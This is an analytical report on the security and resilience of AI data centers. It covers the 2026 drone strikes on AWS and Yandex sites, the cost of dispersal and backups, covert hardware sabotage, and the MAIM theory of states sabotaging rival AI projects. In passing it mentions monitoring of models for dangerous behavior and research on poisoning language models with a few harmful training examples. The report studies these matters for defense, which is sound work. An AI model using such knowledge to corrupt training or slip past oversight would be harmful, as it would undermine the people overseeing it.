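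Running costs can also be high. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models for dangerous behavior adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. That estimate is not for meeting SL5, but an SL5 site would probably need similar monitoring.

Strict isolation could also slow research. The draft limits the slowdown by keeping most experiments outside the enclaves, where the rules are looser. Developers may also accept delays when they think the danger is serious. After its August incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted the biggest run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many other research jobs also had to wait for a tougher security standard. These pauses were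 temporary, but SL5's restrictions would apply every day.

A skeptic could object that no company would accept so much isolation, and that a leading state would get in anyway if the model were its top priority. The Task Force responds to the first objection by proposing to prepare SL5 now and decide later whether to use it. As for the second, SL5 is defined only as security that could plausibly thwart most such operations. But strong security would also help against weaker attackers, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make those attackers more capable.

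Staff vetting may be the weakest part of the plan. A company can have applicants fill in a form like the one for government clearances and interview them and their references, but it can check only the records that private firms may lawfully use. State laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees. It is unclear how to vet foreign staff to the same standard. The draft partly makes up for these gaps by requiring two people for sensitive actions, so that one spy cannot act alone, but Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that private vetting is enough.

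The US government could help with clearances, threat intelligence, and encryption devices that only it and its contractors can buy. It could also inspect the buildings. Under the draft, the developer's own security chief certifies them, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether that provides real assurance. Any developer that accepted this help would give the government more influence over who works at its sites and what equipment they use.

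## How badly can an attack on a large site set AI back?

An attack that disabled a developer's largest site could delay the developer's work by several months, mainly because chips and buildings take a long time to replace. It would not erase the developer's models if copies existed elsewhere, and most of the world's AI compute would keep running. The best evidence comes from 2026, when Iran and Ukraine struck data centers with drones. There is no public sign that anyone trained a frontier model at those sites, so the strikes are better evidence of how cloud services recover than of how AI research would.

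### Iran's strikes on Amazon sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into regions, such as Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A region contains several *availability zones*, each with one or more data centers that should keep working if another zone fails. Customers choose whether to keep their data in one zone, several zones or several regions.

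On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. AWS said a drone struck near the Bahrain building, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

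Both regions had outages, and customers had to move their work to Amazon data centers elsewhere. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage there affected more zones than its redundancy could withstand.

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, even if they had kept a second copy elsewhere in the country. It also could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE's three zones, and it was still working on the other two. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that most customers had by then restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

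Nobody outside Amazon knows how long the repairs will take. Six months after the first strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised news "in the coming months." It plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine along with email, taxi, payment and cloud services. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers within a week. The table combines the accounts in Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) and Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

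| Date | Site | Immediate result | AI supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of October 7–8 | Sasovo | Fire; the whole site shut down | Two |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Several modules knocked out | None reported |
| Weekend of October 10–11 | Vladimir | The whole site shut down | One |

The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2's computing hardware. Even so, users had trouble with email, taxis, food deliveries and stored files, and some could not reach their money in Yandex Pay. Yandex Cloud also hosts other companies' services, so news sites, an airport's website and glucose monitors for people with diabetes had problems too. Yandex users in at least six other countries reported failures.

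Yandex moved its most important systems to reserve sites it had already prepared, and the government helped it find more space. It also arranged for three competing cloud companies to take in customers. By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, the main functions of all its services were working again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

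Restoring access to stored data took longer. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске»* (2026) reported that users of Yandex Disk, a file storage service, could access 99.55% of their data by November 19. Vedomosti reported that this had risen to 99.99% by December 2.

Some business customers lost data. Yandex said on November 10 that it could not restore 2.84% of the customer data in Yandex Cloud, which might amount to about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

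The buildings will take even longer. Experts consulted by Kommersant expected Yandex to need about six months to replace the damaged equipment. Others thought restoring all the damaged Russian infrastructure could take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). The article also lists a site of the bank Sber and one of the social network VKontakte among the targets.

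Yandex trained AI models at two of the three sites. Its three supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, went into service in 2020 and 2021, and ranked between 101st and 161st in the world in June 2026, so they were far from the frontier. Yandex says all three supercomputers survived and that it is setting them up elsewhere, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников* (2026).

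Before that news, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* said that Russia could not easily replace the A100s. But it also said the strikes would probably have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the United States and China.

### Hard to defend, slow to replace

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, data centers are vulnerable because they are large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on each other. Chips need constant power and cooling, so damage to either system can stop them even if the chips are unharmed. Some of the power and cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where a fence cannot protect it from an attack from the air.

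Attacks also cost far less than their targets. *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026) reports that drones often cost less than $50,000. A 1-gigawatt site such as the one under construction in the UAE costs about $30 billion, or 600,000 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the danger, because many drones miss and one hit rarely destroys a whole site. At Kaluga, the strike knocked out several modules and left the rest of the data center standing.

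Most frontier compute is in the United States, far from any current war. Stein, an investor, argues that distance gives less protection than it used to, and points out that in 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia by truck and attacked air bases thousands of miles from the border. Still, the risk to a site in Ohio is surely much lower than to one in the Gulf. Whether a rival state would attack American sites depends on deterrence as much as engineering.

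After a serious strike, the owner has to make the site safe, find out what still works, rebuild, order equipment, and test it all. Even without an attack, buildings at Abilene that looked nearly complete needed about seven more months before they were running. Replacement chips come from a few suppliers, and everyone else is waiting for chips from them too. A large owner could divert chips meant for a new site, which would speed up the repair but delay the new site.

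### Three sites out of four, or out of twenty

An attack that disables three sites removes 75% of a developer's capacity if that capacity is spread equally over four sites, but only 15% if it is spread equally over twenty. In general, disabling k of n equal sites removes k/n of the capacity.

Real sites differ in size, and a well-informed attacker would choose the largest. Larch's three sites have 50%, 30% and 20% of its compute, so losing the largest would remove half of its capacity instead of a third.

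Spreading compute across more sites helps less against accidents. If each site has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, a developer loses 5% of its capacity on average whether it has four sites or twenty. At least one site will fail in 19% of years with four sites and in 64% of years with twenty. Each failure takes out less capacity when there are more sites, so spreading out still protects against a disaster.

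A developer's growth determines how long a loss matters. Suppose its capacity was going to triple in the next year, as the world's did in 2025, and an attack permanently removes a share f of what it has now. If its new sites still open on schedule, it returns to its old capacity after t years, where:

3ᵗ − f = 1, so t = ln(1 + f) / ln 3

| Share of capacity lost | Time to regain the old capacity | Shortfall against the original plan after a year |
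|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 months | 5% |
| 40% | 3.7 months | 13% |
| 75% | 6.1 months | 25% |

The middle row matches the central estimate of the share of Anthropic's compute at its largest site at the end of 2025. By late 2026, that share had probably fallen to about 20%, which would take two months to replace. These estimates are optimistic in assuming that the attacker doesn't strike again or delay construction elsewhere. If capacity only doubled each year, recovering from a 40% loss would take nearly six months.

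An attack on one site could change which company is ahead, but it could hardly set back AI worldwide. Even the largest site had about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and with the total tripling each year, the world adds that much in about ten days.

### Lost time, lost chips and lost weights

An attack can cost a developer computing time, hardware or the weights of a model, and each loss needs a different remedy.

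Weights are the easiest to protect. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes. To resume an unfinished training run, Larch also needs the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, which can make the saved file several times larger. Larch can send a 16-terabyte file to another site in about 21 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The data Yandex's customers may have lost would fill more than 6,000 such files, so backing up a model is a small task by cloud standards.

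Suppose an attack destroys Larch's largest site 60 days into a 100-day training run. If Larch sends a copy of the model to its second site every day, it loses at most one day of training and has at most 41 days of work left. The second site has three-fifths as much compute, so the rest of the run takes up to about 68 days there. If Larch has no copy elsewhere, it has to start again, and the whole run takes about 167 days at the second site.

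| What Larch does after the attack | Run finishes on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the second site from yesterday's copy | Day 128 | 4 weeks |
| Starts again at the second site, without a copy | Day 227 | 18 weeks |
| Keeps yesterday's copy but waits six months for repairs | Day 281 | 26 weeks |

The backup therefore saves 14 weeks, but only because Larch has chips to use it on. If Larch had the backup but had to wait for repairs, the run would finish later than if Larch had lost the weights but had a second site ready.

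Continuing at the second site also reduces Larch's capacity to serve customers, because it was using that site to answer their requests. If it switches the whole site to training, only the foreign site is left to serve them, with two-fifths of the former capacity. Larch therefore can't fully maintain both its research and its service. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so a developer like it could lose a large site and keep its service running by suspending research.

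Amazon's customers had an easier time because they could rent ordinary servers in other regions. Spare AI chips are harder to find. Justin Copie, whose company sells Amazon's cloud services, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for inference is.

An outage is expensive even if every chip survives, because the idle chips at a 1-gigawatt site lose about $250 million in value each month. But the operator can move intact chips to another site. The buildings that housed Yandex's supercomputers stopped operating, but the machines survived, so the company lost the use of them for a time and didn't have to replace them. Moving a frontier site's chips would be much harder, because few empty buildings have hundreds of megawatts of power and liquid cooling.

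Every backup is also another copy that could be stolen. Encrypting it and keeping the key elsewhere removes most of that risk, but the backup is unusable if the attack that destroys the original also destroys the key.

### What separate sites have in common

Counting sites can overstate safety if the sites depend on the same grid, water supply, fiber or supplier. In July 2024, a single fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused brief dips in voltage, and protective equipment at many data centers switched them to backup power. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

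The data centers' protection systems worked as intended, but the grid suddenly had much more power than its customers were using. Voltage rose, and operators had to bring it back down. If a grid could not absorb such a swing, the disruption could spread to sites far from the original fault.

The 1,500 megawatts came from many buildings, but the computing hardware at Colossus 2 alone uses almost that much. A single campus could soon cause a swing of that size. Some new sites also lack backup generators for their AI chips, so a fault that would not interrupt an ordinary data center could stop a training run there.

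Suppose a developer has twenty equal sites, four on each of five regional grids. Disabling three sites would remove 15% of the developer's capacity, while blacking out three grids would remove 60%. Backup generators would reduce the loss until their fuel ran out.

Cooling can fail across a region too, for example in a heat wave or when several sites lose the same water supply. Fiber damage mainly threatens multi-site training, where a broken link can interrupt work at two undamaged sites. Each site could still serve users if it had another internet connection. In October 2026, Iran's security chief threatened undersea cables as well as data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

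Yandex's customers found that redundancy within one company has limits. After the third strike, Yandex advised them not to rely only on switching between parts of its cloud. Customers who could move to a competitor were safer, although two competitors in the same area may share a power line or a repair contractor.

### Sabotage without an explosion

A saboteur may prefer damage that looks accidental. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they reach a data center. Many suppliers and operators share responsibility for preventing this, so each may assume another has checked the equipment.

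The report highlights parts made in China as a particular concern because a Chinese agency might have them altered and the Chinese government could refuse to sell them. A refusal could slow construction and leave an owner unable to repair a damaged site. Buying parts elsewhere reduces both risks but does not remove them. IAPS notes that products from other countries may also be susceptible.

Small, lasting damage can set AI back as much as a dramatic attack. If hidden faults reduced a site's output by 10% for a year, the developer would lose as much computing time as in a five-week shutdown. The developer might never suspect an attack, since hardware at the largest sites fails daily anyway.

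Backups are a weaker defense against corruption than against destruction. Suppose a tampered component starts corrupting Larch's model on day 30 of training, and Larch notices on day 60. Every copy it saved in those 30 days contains the damage. Larch can go back to day 29 if it kept a copy from then, but if it kept only the last week's copies, it has to start over.

Larch could repeat a sample of its calculations on another machine and compare the results. The two machines would need different components, or they might produce the same error. Repeating 1% of the calculations would take about 1% of Larch's compute and would soon reveal a frequent fault, but it might miss a rare one.

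Attackers can also interfere with training data. Help Net Security cites research finding that the number of harmful examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The risk from bad data has little to do with geography, since a model trained at twenty sites can learn from the same data as a model trained at one. Geography also matters little if a developer installs the same faulty part at every site. Spreading compute over more sites protects against covert sabotage only if the sites differ in their suppliers, software or staff.

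According to Help Net Security, researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories included physical and covert attacks in a model of competition between two AI powers. In the model, an attacker can intrude into power and cooling controls instead of launching a strike, which leaves less evidence of who did it. The model maps how such effects could influence each other but includes no numerical simulation, so it can't be used to estimate the damage. Concern about covert sabotage rests mostly on expert judgment and laboratory research, rather than on evidence like the burned buildings and public outage reports that followed the drone strikes.

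IAPS expects companies to spend too little on preventing such an attack, because rivals and the public would bear part of the harm. It recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. A company may dismiss a strange failure as chance, but that would be harder to do if it knew that two other companies had had the same failure.

### The UAE's revised campus

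The most ambitious change of plan after the March strikes is in the UAE. The original design was a single 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. Officials are now likely to spread most of it over a network of sites around the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Four of the six anonymous sources Reuters spoke to described this change.

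The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion site where OpenAI is a partner. Iran's armed forces threatened the site in an April video that included a map, but no strike followed. Sources expect construction to continue with extra protection from air attack. Officials are considering building some later sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other measures under discussion include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and additional backup power and cooling.

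G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the standards expected of critical infrastructure. It neither confirmed nor denied the new design. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

If the reports are right, the first gigawatt will still put 20% of the planned capacity in one place. Suppose the UAE divides the other 4 gigawatts equally among eight sites. Losing any one of those would remove 10%. Losing the first site and two of the others would remove 40%, while losing the original campus would have removed all of it.

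All nine sites would still be in one small country, within range of the same missiles. The March attack damaged two separate AWS facilities in the UAE, so the distance between them didn't help much. Sites abroad would protect better against a war in the Gulf, but the UAE would have less control over them.

### Dispersal, hardening and air defense

The UAE plan combines dispersal, which limits how much one attack can destroy, hardening, which limits the damage from a hit, and air defense, which is meant to prevent the hit. No good public figures exist for what hardening or air defense would cost at an AI data center.

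| Defense | Main costs | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Fiber, permits, and separate staff and guards for each site | Shared grids and suppliers; more copies of the weights to steal |
| Hardening | Stronger or underground buildings, and slower construction | Outdoor cooling, power lines and fiber |
| Air defense | Interceptors, sensors and crews, usually with the government's involvement | Large attacks, falling debris, covert sabotage and grid failures |

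Dispersal may be the cheapest option if the developer plans it from the start. In Epoch AI's design for a training run over 23 sites, connecting the sites costs less than 1% as much as the data centers, though this excludes the cost of extra guards and staff. To keep the other sites working after a strike, the developer also needs decoupled training or separate jobs for each site.

Yandex is also spreading its cloud across new, independent sites in several Russian regions and has turned on backups by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). It is keeping secret where the new zones are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Small sites are easier to keep secret, and Epoch AI has trouble finding those under 100 megawatts. But a gigawatt of capacity would need more than ten of them, and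 a hostile state has better satellites than a research group.

Hardening is most useful for protecting the chips, which make up more than 60% of the cost in Epoch AI's design. An underground hall could keep them intact even if an attack wrecked the cooling equipment above. The site would still stop working, but the owner would have to wait for replacement pumps and fans rather than tens of thousands of scarce processors. The thick walls, like the shielding for SL5, have to be built during construction.

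A developer or government can put its best air defenses around four sites more easily than around twenty, which favors concentration. But even a good system lets some drones through. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, an attack by 20 drones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Even an intercepted drone can damage a building, as falling debris may have done in Bahrain.

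Stein argues that companies should compare these costs with the losses they might prevent, rather than consider only what a site costs to build and run. He gives no figures for data centers, but the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE allows a rough calculation. If an attack destroyed a quarter of the site it hit, the loss at a single site of that size would be $7.5 billion. If the owner split the same capacity evenly across five sites, the loss would be $1.5 billion, which is $6 billion less.

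If dispersal adds 5% to the price, or $1.5 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of an attack during the equipment's lifetime is above 25%. A risk that high is conceivable in the Gulf, where insurance has already become more expensive, but very unlikely in Iowa. Counting the value of months of lost research would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

The people who choose a site don't necessarily bear those losses. Two days after the first strike, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone attacks. An owner who can pass the losses on to customers has less reason to pay for a second site, so developers that rent their compute may have to demand one in their contracts.

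## Would rival states sabotage each other's data centers to stop an AI race?

A state that feared a rival's AI project might well sabotage it, and large sites in known places make that easier. The theory that the threat of such sabotage could prevent a race is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. But destroying even a dozen American sites would probably delay AI in the United States by months rather than years, and it is unclear whether the threat would restrain a determined government or provoke a war.

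### The argument for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the theory. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it well before anyone else might be able to dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Both dangers give rivals a reason to disable a superintelligence project before it is finished. If every state expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

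The argument has four main premises:

1. Rivals can see a dangerous project coming.
2. They can hit the sites it depends on.
3. The damage lasts long enough to matter.
4. The conflict stays limited.

A state would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives its rival a chance to back down.

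The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival's project is complete, not in response to an attack. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it instead to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

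### What the threat needs from geography

Sabotage is a more credible threat when a project depends on a few large sites that are easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too big and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier warned in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state might eventually hide its compute, harden it, or spread it across many sites.

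Spreading a single training run across several sites protects it only if the others can keep training when one is hit, as they can with decoupled training.

Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to keep compute concentrated and exposed. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one reader who defended the theory suggested that states might agree to centralize their compute, or threaten to attack any large underground data center. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forgoing SL5 security among the policies that would suit someone who wants MAIM to work. Weaker security would let rivals see more of what a project was doing and disrupt it by hacking instead of bombing. It would also make the weights easier to steal, so a country can't fully pursue both MAIM and the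 protections in the SL5 draft.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building large AI data centers in remote areas. They call this "city avoidance," after the Cold War practice of placing missile silos far from major cities. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, which might make it easier for the attacked state to respond with restraint.

Companies have not followed the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to build data centers away from cities. Both Colossus sites are in Memphis, and several of Google's are around Omaha. Moving the buildings would protect people nearby from the blast, but civilians could still lose services they depend on, as Yandex's users did. A remote site used only for training would come closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues want, especially if it had its own power supply.

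Placing data centers far from cities makes a threat to attack them easier to believe, but it may also make a government more willing to carry out the threat.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that overseas data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An adversary might consider an American company's site in the Gulf a safer target than one in Texas, because hitting it would damage an American project without striking American soil.

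### Knowing when to strike

Satellites can show where a data center is and roughly how much power it uses, but not what its chips are computing. Even capacity is easy to misjudge. Epoch AI's first estimate for Meta's Prometheus, in May 2026, was nearly twice its later one. Governments also have spies and hackers, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliably watching a rival's progress is harder than the theory's proponents admit.

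The observer also needs to know what to look for. Hendrycks has proposed an "intelligence recursion" as a red line, meaning thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticizes this red line in *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that gives his own views. He argues that automation increases gradually, so a developer can keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The final stage might also go too fast for anyone to respond. And developers can improve a finished model with further training or better software tools, so a dangerous advance could happen without a conspicuous new training run.

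Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. They point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. If talks fail to settle what is unacceptable, they argue, a state can communicate it with a small early attack.

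The power grid is an imperfect comparison, because everyone would notice a national blackout. A rival might not notice when AI research goes from mostly to fully automated, and its spies might disagree about whether it has happened. The victim of an early attack might misunderstand it, either by not knowing what had provoked it or by mistaking the damage for one of the hardware faults that large sites have every day.

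Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. He suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe far more easily than research progress. But such a line would restrict construction that both countries now treat as ordinary business, and would delay some of AI's benefits.

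### How much would an attacker have to destroy?

Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. To set the United States back six months by destroying chips, China would have to destroy 73% of existing US computing capacity (3^0.5 − 1 = 0.73), assuming that capacity was going to triple in the next year and new sites still opened on schedule.

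The table applies the same calculation to the sites of late 2025, when the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute.

| Sites destroyed | Whose compute | Share lost | Time to regain the old capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic's | 40% | 3.7 months |
| New Carlisle | The United States' | 4% | 2 weeks |
| Both Colossus sites | SpaceX's | 90% | 7 months |
| The 13 large American sites Epoch AI tracked | The United States' | 24% | 2.3 months |

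An attack on a single city could thus have set one developer back by more than six months, but its American competitors would have kept working. Even after losing all 13 sites, the United States would have had over three times as much compute as China. Much of the remaining compute would have been unsuitable for frontier training, so the actual delay could have been longer. Still, the figures support an objection by Michael Mazarr of RAND, who argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

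An American attack on China would face a different difficulty, because China's compute is spread over smaller sites that are harder to find than America's. China had roughly 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and destroying 73% of that would have meant destroying the equivalent of 22 sites the size of Huawei's Horinger campus. But because China has less compute in total, it is less able than America to absorb a loss.

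Better methods also make up for lost hardware. If they keep halving the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a developer that lost half its chips could match its old results eight months later without replacing any. Its competitors would also have improved by then, so it would not regain its old lead.

An attacker could also go after the supply of new hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could cut off deliveries of the most advanced AI hardware for months, or even years, because its production is easy to disrupt. New data centers might then not open on time. Because TSMC makes virtually all advanced AI chips, stopping its factories could do more lasting harm than destroying any data center, though it would hurt every country that buys from TSMC.

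Covert sabotage has had limited success. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has also watched war games about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not seen it stop either one. War games are weak evidence because the results depend on what the players and organizers believe about sabotage.

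A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere is the one attack that could disable sites everywhere, because its electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set American AI back by years. Spreading data centers around the country would not help much, but such an attack would be an act of nuclear war.

### Would the threat change a government's mind?

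Sabotage might delay an AI project without deterring states from starting one. In a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues observed that a state that gives up its AI program is about as badly off as one that loses it to an attack. A state that expects sabotage may therefore decide it has nothing to lose by pursuing a program anyway.

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Suppose a project costs *c*, success is worth *V*, and sabotage has a probability *q* of stopping it. A state that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead if:

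(1 − q) × V > c

If success is worth 100 times the project's cost, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time to deter a state from pursuing it. The table above suggests only a very large attack would come close to that rate.

An attacker could threaten punishment as well as sabotage. If the state building the AI also expected to lose 50 times the project's cost, whatever the outcome, sabotage would have to work only 49% of the time to deter it. Abecassis expects states to turn to such threats, which are more likely to lead to a wider war, because sabotage alone is weak. He also notes, in MAIM's favor, that governments tend to dislike risk, so a fairly high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if the average outcome looked good.

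Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage has to divert money from research to defenses, and it may choose less threatening methods. If it rejects inspections and keeps racing, its rivals learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue at all costs under such pressure. Their claim that MAIM slows and shapes a race is easier to defend than the claim that it prevents one.

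### Escalation between nuclear powers

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM gives both sides a reason to strike early. If a state might become safe from attack once its AI is good enough, a rival that waits too long could lose its chance to strike. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might start a war over a mistaken report. He and his colleagues called this a possible "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

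Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make it less chaotic. Their argument depends on states being about as willing to attack without MAIM as with it. One reason to doubt this, which Wildeford and Delaney had already raised, is that governments now treat training a model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as clearly unacceptable. Promoting MAIM as a doctrine could weaken that restraint before states agree on any limits.

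Even a cyberattack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, though that statement was not specifically about AI. Physical strikes would be more dangerous, particularly for China. Delaney says China's long-range missiles apparently can't strike the United States in a way that Americans would know was non-nuclear. China might destroy an isolated data center with a conventional warhead, but American commanders would have to decide how to respond before it landed.

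Delaney uses these considerations to make a rough forecast, with China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that, if China expected this, its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Changing every estimate by ten percentage points in the same direction would lower the result to 15% or raise it to 39%. These are one researcher's judgments, and the 60% for a successful attack looks high given how much compute China would have to disable.

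### What the 2026 strikes add

Iran's and Ukraine's strikes support the premise that attackers can hit data centers and cause damage that takes months to repair. They provide very little evidence about deterrence, because neither country was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence and the known damage was mainly to cloud services. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iran was retaliating for the US-Israeli campaign against it and later published a list of dozens of other sites run by American companies. Ukraine was already fighting Russia.

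Russia did not respond to the Yandex strikes with nuclear weapons, even though it has them and Ukraine does not. This is some evidence that an attack on data centers need not lead to unlimited escalation. But the two countries had already been at war for years, so the strikes were a smaller escalation than similar strikes between the United States and China would be in peacetime. They are a better guide to what might happen if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish in that case.

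After the strikes, the UAE reportedly planned to spread out and harden its AI campus rather than abandon it, which is also relevant to the theory. The UAE is not seeking world dominance, but a state seeking it would have even more reason to respond that way.

### Preparing to attack, or to survive an attack

In September 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* on a study by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the study, which is not US policy, Stokes recommends that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others start working out what intelligence they would need to strike Chinese data centers that train or run *artificial general intelligence*, AI with broadly human-level abilities. He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according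 to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

Chinese media reacted angrily. The news site Guancha (2026), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, accused Stokes of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Kankan News (2026), in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了*, quoted a Shanghai AI researcher and attributed the idea to American anxiety. Neither article states an official Chinese position, but they suggest that talk of preparing for strikes may alarm a rival long before any red line is settled.

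RAND researchers have proposed the opposite approach. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Because neither would fully trust the promise, he also recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

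Hendrycks and Khoja see a heavily hardened and opaque project as a cause for panic because nobody can check or stop it, while Mazarr thinks it removes the temptation to strike first. Which view is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many gradual steps, none of which would give one country complete dominance. In that case, protecting data centers would do little to weaken security. If one state could pull far ahead within months, its rivals would have good reason to fear data centers they could not reach.

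## Can a government seize a data center, and what would it gain?

A government can seize a data center on its territory by force, but the building and its chips may not give it a working AI model. To get one, it usually also needs encryption keys and skilled staff, which it can often obtain more easily by pressuring the company. In June 2026, the US government sent an American developer a letter that made it withdraw two models. Concentrating compute at a few sites makes physical seizure easier, but it makes little difference to a government that can act through the law.

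### Four kinds of control

A government could occupy the building, give orders to the people who operate it, compel the developer to provide a service, or restrict what the developer may release.

| Kind of control | What the state gets | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Occupying the building | Chips and encrypted copies of the weights | Keys, remote administration, spare parts, staff |
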